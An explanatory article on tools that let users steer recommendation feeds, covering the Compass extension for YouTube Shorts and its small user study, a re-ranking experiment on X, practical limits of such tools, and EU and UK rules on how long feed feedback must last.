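Compass, built by Barua and colleagues, is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that leaves the platform's recommender in place and keeps correcting it. People create "See More" and "Avoid" preferences. YouTube loads the next few videos in advance, which gives the extension time to check them. For each one, an AI model writes a short description based on the title, other details and three still images, and Compass measures how closely the description matches the person's preferences.

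If a video clearly matches an "Avoid" preference, Compass removes it before the person sees it. If the match is uncertain, it prompts the person to say whether the video fits. It also suggests new preferences, for instance when someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one.

For "See More" preferences, Compass imitates how people train their feeds by hand. If fewer than 6 percent of the videos over 48 hours match a preference, it searches for matching videos, then watches and likes some of them in a background tab. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts a matching video directly into the feed.

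The researchers tested Compass with 15 people over 10 days. Eight used the full system, and the other seven used a simpler version. The simpler version let people write the same kinds of preferences and filter out unwanted videos, but they had to open a separate page to change a preference or retrain the feed. Each person could complete up to five half-hour sessions on a computer, and the researchers asked them not to use YouTube with the same account at other times.

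| Result | Full Compass | Simpler version | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched videos that matched a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% | Yes |
| Viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | Yes |
| Watched videos that matched an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% | No |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Rounds of background training, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 | Yes |
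| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 | Yes |

The "Avoid" result compares two versions that both had a filter, so it doesn't show that Compass failed to remove unwanted videos, or how filtering compares with no filtering. The researchers also counted matches afterwards with a looser standard than either filter had used, so the remaining videos include some that weren't similar enough for the filters to remove. With only seven or eight people per group, the study could also have missed a real difference between the versions.

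The study therefore offers little evidence about the feature most relevant to someone who wants less politics. Yet among the preferences that the researchers grouped under politics and conflict, seven were for avoiding such content and two were for seeing more of it.

The study is more informative about whether people keep their preferences up to date. The seven people with the simpler version changed an existing preference only once between them, and one forgot that the system existed. They retrained their feeds less than twice each on average, even though they saw less of what they had asked for. Social Media Today likewise predicts that people won't use Instagram's topic list, because they want convenience more than control. People in the Compass group did answer the questions that appeared inside their feeds, which suggests this neglect isn't inevitable.

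Of the 92 changes that Compass users made, 76 were marking a video as a good or bad example, and only 10 were revisions to the text. People may find it easier to recognise what they meant than to describe it precisely in advance. A platform that offers only a text box could therefore miss most of the corrections its users would give.

The full system's feeds already contained many wanted videos in the first session and stayed at about that level. In the simpler version, the share of wanted videos grew by about six percentage points per session but was still lower at the end. Compass therefore kept the feed steady for 10 days, but only while repeatedly training YouTube and inserting 107 videos, about 13 per person. The results don't separate the effect of what YouTube had learned from the effect of what Compass was adding. The study ended with the sessions, so it didn't measure what the feeds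 looked like after people removed the extension.

Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. They recruited through personal contacts, most participants were between 18 and 24, and they alternated people between the two versions without randomising. People may also have paid more attention to the questions because the system was new. A longer study could stop the background training for half the participants after a month, while leaving the filter on, and check how quickly the two groups' feeds diverged.

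### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

The best-known experiment with outside re-ranking is much larger, but its participants didn't write any instructions. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) recruited 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days, a browser extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, without X's cooperation, while control groups kept the usual order.

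People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The change is small, but it took only ten days and didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Because the extension assigned people at random and changed only this kind of content, the result is strong evidence that the order of posts affected their feelings.

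The experiment's main results cover the period when the extension was changing the feed, so they don't show whether these effects lasted months after it stopped. When people unfollowed partisan influencers in other experiments, the improvement lasted at least six months. The comparison is rough because the participants and the content differed. But unfollowing changes something the platform stores, so the person doesn't need to keep any software running.

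The experiment also shows that a feed can become less hostile without the user rejecting anything. But the researchers chose what to demote. If a platform did the same for everyone, it would have to decide which political statements count as hostile, and users who disagreed would need a way to opt out. Outside tools could let each person decide what to demote, if the platform lets those tools work.

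### What outside tools can't control

An extension can reorder only the posts it can read. Barua and colleagues chose YouTube Shorts because the data it sends to the browser in advance is fairly easy to interpret. If YouTube changed the format, Compass could stop working until someone repaired it. Extensions like this work on computers, but people watch short videos mostly on phones. The researchers think a phone version might be possible through accessibility features, which let other software read and operate an app, but they haven't built one.

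A re-ranking tool also depends on what the platform supplies. If 40 of the 50 posts that reach the browser are about politics, moving them down leaves only 10 others to put first. If the tool removed them instead, it would have to get more posts from the platform or from a search to fill the feed. Compass could add videos this way, but one participant was still disappointed that the topics she had asked for didn't appear equally often. A custom feed on Bluesky avoids much of this problem because it can select the posts itself.

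Checking every post also costs money. Someone who watches 200 short videos a day, as the TikTok data donors did after four months, would need about 6,000 video descriptions a month. Compass sends this work to a commercial AI provider, and the research team paid for it during the study. A public version would need subscribers, a sponsor or a cheaper model. It would also send information about a person's viewing to another company, which could put off people who wanted more control partly to protect their privacy.

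Compass's accuracy is also limited because it can't study a whole video in the few seconds before it appears, so it relies on the title, other details and a few images. In a test on 408 pairs of preferences and videos labelled by participants, Compass's method scored 0.68 without example videos and 0.73 with two on F1, a measure that combines missed matches and false alarms. If both kinds of error were equally common, 0.73 would mean that 27 of every 100 unwanted videos got through and that 27 of every 100 removed videos were ones the person hadn't meant to exclude. The live system used a stricter threshold, which should wrongly remove fewer videos but let more unwanted ones through.

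Such mistakes matter more for politics than for snowboarding. One person might consider a calm video about housing costs political while another might not, and a title or still image may not reveal the speaker's tone. Written instructions let people explain these differences, but the software still has to recognise them in each post.

### Does the law require controls to have a lasting effect?

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them, but it doesn't set a minimum time for a user's feedback to stay in effect. The Dutch ruling against Meta, which relied partly on this article, protects people's choice between feeds, not a request for less politics within one. If a platform explained that it combines such requests with later behaviour, Article 27 wouldn't clearly require it to give the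 requests priority.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further. According to Trattner, they recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback that has swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary and don't cover adults, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, includes a measure on negative feedback in its children's safety codes under the Online Safety Act. Services covered by the measure should let children reject recommended content and should use that feedback in later recommendations. But the measure sets no minimum for how long the feedback must affect recommendations, and services can meet their underlying safety duties in other ways.

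Trattner suggests that the EU could close this gap with the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission is still preparing. He would require platforms to honour a user's explicit pause or removal of a topic for its stated duration. This rule would be easier to enforce than a general duty to respect preferences, because researchers could pause a topic on test accounts, watch a few videos about it, and check whether the topic returned before the pause ended.
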